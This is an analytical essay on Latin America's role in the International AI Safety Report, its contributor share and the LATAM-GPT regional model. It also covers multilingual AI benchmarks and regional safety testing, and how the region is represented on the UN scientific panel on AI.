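Five of the 75 contributors to the interim report of May 2024 came from Latin America. André de Carvalho, Raquel Pezoa and José Ramón López Portillo sat on the Expert Advisory Panel as the nominees of Brazil, Chile and Mexico, and Teresa Ludermir and Soto were senior advisers. The same five were among the 96 contributors to the January 2025 report and the 93 people named in the citation for the 2026 edition. Their share fell from 6.7% to 5.2%, then rose to 5.4%.

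Only four of the five are certain to work at Latin American institutions, so the count depends a little on the definition. The July 2025 list of the panel members who advise Bengio describes the fifth, López Portillo, as managing director of a firm called LobsterTel and gives no location.

People at Latin American institutions could criticise the text, but none were listed in the writing group for any of these editions. The lists give institutions, not nationalities, so some writers may come from the region and work elsewhere. Among the outside reviewers, none of the civil society organisations that commented on the 2026 draft is recognisably Latin American.

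Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025*, put the region's share of the world's population at 8.8% and its share of global AI investment at 1.12%. The region's share of contributors lies between the two, so whether five contributors are too few depends on which figure is used. That share owes more to diplomacy than to any judgement about expertise, because panel seats went to the countries that Britain had invited to Bletchley Park, only three of which were Latin American. Argentina, Colombia and Peru have no nominee, and neither does any country in Central America or the Caribbean.

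### The AI R&D divide, bias and language

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that AI research and development, including studies of AI's effects on society, took place mostly in Western countries and China. More Latin American contributors could have pointed out gaps in that research, but the report could only synthesize studies that had already been published.

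Both early editions had a section on this concentration, the AI R&D divide. In January 2025, Bengio reported that developers in the United States had produced 56% of the notable general-purpose models of 2023. He named the rising cost of development as the main cause and warned that poorer countries could become dependent on others. Efforts to close the divide by widening access to computing power, training people and releasing models openly had not succeeded, and there was little evidence about what would. This finding is awkward for Soto's proposal, which relies heavily on sharing and openness.

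The 2026 edition no longer has a separate section on the divide, and Bengio and colleagues left out bias when they narrowed the scope. Its only sections on systemic risks cover labour markets and human autonomy. Latin America still has five contributors, but the divide and bias are two of the subjects closest to its situation. Bengio and colleagues do warn that risks may take different forms in different countries because adoption, infrastructure and institutions vary.

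The report also cites an evaluation across 83 languages, which found that models performed much worse in those with non-Latin scripts or little digital text. In another study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia.

Neither result is strong evidence about Spanish or Portuguese, which use the Latin script and have plenty of text online. *LatamQA*, a set of questions about the region's culture, is a more direct test. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026), the French model Mistral-large scored 85.4% on the Spanish American questions in Spanish and 81.8% in English. On Brazilian questions it scored 84.3% in Portuguese and 83.0% in English, so using the region's main languages did not lower its scores. It did slightly better on questions about Spain, at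 87.6% in Spanish. The 83-language study is probably much more relevant to speakers of indigenous languages such as Mapudungun.

Safeguards can also weaken outside English. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares models' safety scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 670 English prompts and for a full set of 2,680 prompts in four languages. The 12 models that scored below the maximum averaged 0.03 lower on the full set. A quarter of that set is in English, so the drop for the other three languages must be closer to 0.04. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both. By mid-2026, the gap had disappeared in the safest models tested but remained in some smaller ones.

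The 2026 edition's figure for AI adoption in Latin America already looks out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that adoption probably remained below 10% across much of the region. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimates that 29.7% of working-age people in Costa Rica, 24% in Chile and 20.2% in Brazil used AI in the second quarter of 2026. Different ways of measuring may explain some of the gap. Even so, these countries now have many users and a direct interest in the systems' safety.

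### Soto's argument for collaboration

In the 2025 interview with RedCLARA, Soto said that Latin America was falling further behind. Governments had written strategies without the money to carry them out, while AI grew at an "overwhelming" pace in Europe, Asia and North America. Large models also needed more computing power than any one country in the region could supply, he said. He concluded that Latin American countries should pool their data and computers and share the results openly. He contrasted this approach with those of the United States, which protects its big technology companies, China, which combines state protection and some open-source work, and Europe, which emphasises regulation and "AI factories".

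Much of the evidence for this comes from ILIA, which CENIA produces with ECLAC, the UN's regional economic commission. The index scores countries on three dimensions: enabling factors such as infrastructure and talent; research, development and adoption; and governance. It covered 12 countries at first and 19 in 2025. The fourth edition, published on 20 October 2026, covers 20.

TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) gives scores of 71.4 for Chile, 68.4 for Brazil and 67 for Uruguay. Seven countries, including Bolivia, Guatemala and Venezuela, scored below 35. Corvalán (2026) reports in *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA* that this was Chile's fourth year in first place. A Chilean centre co-produces the index, so the ranking deserves some caution, although ECLAC's involvement helps and the same edition shows Chile well behind countries in Europe and Asia.

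The new edition supports Soto's complaint about money. About 85% of the countries have a national AI strategy, but only Brazil and Colombia have a budget for theirs. The evidence for his claim that the gap is widening is weaker. In the 2025 edition, Soto and colleagues found that the region had fallen further below the global average in AI talent since 2022. Pablo Barceló, a CENIA researcher, said at the 2026 launch that the region was much more mature than four years earlier, though important gaps remained. The region could be maturing and still falling further behind if other regions are moving faster.

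Brazil has 92% of the region's processing capacity, according to El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026), and Germany has 29 times as much as Brazil, according to TeleSemana. These figures are good evidence that most Latin American countries can't build large models alone, but weaker evidence for pooling. If every other country in the region gave all its capacity to Brazil, Brazil would gain only about 9%, and Germany would still have about 27 times as much. Smaller countries would gain a great deal from sharing with Brazil, but Brazil would mainly gain data and expertise, so the plan needs Brazilian goodwill or outside money.

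Soto also attributes much of AI's growth over two decades to open tools and data, and mentions the programming frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow. But Meta and Google built those frameworks and chose to release them. The frameworks' success shows that people with few resources can benefit from what rich companies share, but not that openness would let Latin America produce the equivalent.

The 2026 edition supports Soto's case better. It reports that developers with fewer resources can now build capable models through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) and by spreading training across many data centres. A distilled model can't surpass the stronger one, so distillation won't give the region frontier models. Soto may not mind, since he told RedCLARA that he was not particularly concerned about whether the region became a superpower and hoped AI would make its people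 happier and more prosperous.

### LATAM-GPT

Soto's main example of cooperation is LATAM-GPT. Convergencia Latina's *How Latam-GPT was built, the LLM made by and for Latin America* (2026) dates the model's official presentation to 10 February 2026. The developers further trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on regional data. TeleSemana reports that this data contained more than 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in Spanish and Portuguese.

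IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* reported more than 60 institutions and nearly 200 specialists in eight countries at the launch. By October, TeleSemana was reporting about 60 institutions in 15 countries. The February release was a base of code, data and files for developers to adapt. A version that follows instructions, *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (2026), came out on 29 May.

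Getting so many institutions to contribute was an achievement. The project obtained data through formal agreements because the region lacks specific rules on mining text and data for training. Relying on these agreements limited how much data was available.

LATAM-GPT is less independent than its purpose suggests. It was built from a Meta model and runs on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In October 2026 Microsoft promised $250,000 in Azure credits up to February 2027. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for one frontier training run costs about $500 million, or 2,000 times as much. CENIA isn't trying to build a frontier model, but even maintaining a regional one requires regular funding. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* raises this funding problem, along with the loss of researchers to better-paid jobs abroad and the difficulty of attracting users before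 the tools are better than existing ones.

The early test results are mixed. In *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, the blogger vgaraujov compared LATAM-GPT with Meta's own instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 and with two newer, smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B. In *Local Knowledge at a Price*, vgaraujov reports that LATAM-GPT scored below the Llama model on every general test except HeadQA, a set of health exam questions. The two newer models were generally well ahead. The regional training may have made the model forget some of what it had learned, a problem Soto has studied in his continual learning research. Meta may also have done more work on teaching its version to follow instructions.

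The same blogger finds that LATAM-GPT does help with local knowledge, based on CHOCLO, a test with 104,847 questions on subjects such as the region's food, wildlife and traditions. CHOCLO comes from the same CENIA project as the model, so a good result on an independent test would be more convincing. LatamQA could provide one, but its developers had not yet added LATAM-GPT's scores. Mistral-large's results on LatamQA also suggest that general models already leave limited room for improvement on regional questions.

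### Building AI and testing its safety

A stronger regional AI sector would probably increase adoption, but it wouldn't automatically improve safety assessment. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) connects the sector's strength to safety assessment, arguing that when researchers lack computing power and infrastructure, they find it harder to collect and process local data, AI systems represent their societies less well, and their countries have less influence over AI governance.

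Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so it is a more realistic aim for most of the region. A local team could check whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Chilean Spanish or helps write scams that would fool people in Bogotá. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) proposes LatamBoard, a regional website for sharing such tests. It would publish benchmarks under open licences, with a standard procedure for running them so that scores are comparable. The proposal sorts tests by task, then by field and language, because a correct answer in medicine may not be correct in law and Chilean Spanish differs from Colombian. The plan is mainly to measure what AI can do, but safety tests could use the same platform.

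Experience with LATAM-GPT would also help, since people who have trained a model understand how its data and tuning affect its behaviour. It would help less with the frontier risks that are now the report's focus. Assessing whether a leading model could assist a cyberattack or escape control requires access to that model and expertise in those risks, and a regional language model provides neither. The safety benefit would be greatest for harms that depend on language and place.

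In the RedCLARA interview, Soto presented shared computing as a route to development but didn't connect regional capacity with safety testing. At the 2026 ILIA launch, he urged countries to teach people about AI, which he described as part of a computing revolution that began 80 years ago. TeleSemana's article calls him CENIA's "founding director", which doesn't necessarily mean he has stepped down.

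Soto came closest to making the connection in the preface to the 2025 index, which he signed with Rodrigo Durán. They call for rigorous assessment of AI's safety, its "alignment with human objectives", the stability of its reasoning and the reproducibility of its results. This refers to alignment more clearly than anything in the RedCLARA interview. They also recommend measuring how well people use AI, as well as how many use it.

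Soto and Durán argue that better measurement would help governments and companies avoid overly optimistic conclusions about AI, but they stop short of proposing that Latin America build the capacity to test frontier models. In the same preface, they worry that the region's focus on regulatory debates may hold back useful technology. They treat safety assessment as part of using AI well and do not explicitly link it to regional computing or LATAM-GPT.

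### Wider participation and the UN panel

Involving more countries in the assessment has drawbacks, which researchers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the University of Oxford discussed in a 2024 paper, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. A process that has to accommodate more governments and viewpoints tends to be slower, which is a serious problem in such a fast-moving field, and its conclusions may be less coherent. The researchers proposed that several bodies share the work, so that no single report would have to be fast, specialised and fully representative at once.

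Something like this division now exists. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has a broader remit, has 40 members from 37 countries. They serve in a personal capacity, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists four members from Latin America and the Caribbean: Loreto Bravo of Chile, Carlos Coello Coello of Mexico, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis.

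The region has four of the UN's 40 experts, or 10%, roughly twice its share of contributors to the 2026 safety report. The comparison is imperfect because the UN lists members by country and the safety report lists most contributors by institution. The difference in the two groups' roles may matter more, since Mila describes the 40 experts as having developed the UN report, whereas the Latin American contributors to the safety report advised on a text that others wrote.

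The panel also offers some evidence that a small group can include many countries without being slow. Its members' terms began on 12 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, and it published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months later. The interim safety report took about six months. But the panel's report was only preliminary. It left out military uses of AI, and the panel found the evidence on economic and environmental effects too uneven for firm conclusions. The panel's first full annual report, due before a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, will be a better test of its speed.

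Most Latin American countries still have no member, even on the UN panel. Ludermir, Bengio and Bernhard Schölkopf have roles in both the panel and the report. Soto is not on the panel, where Chile's only member is Bravo.
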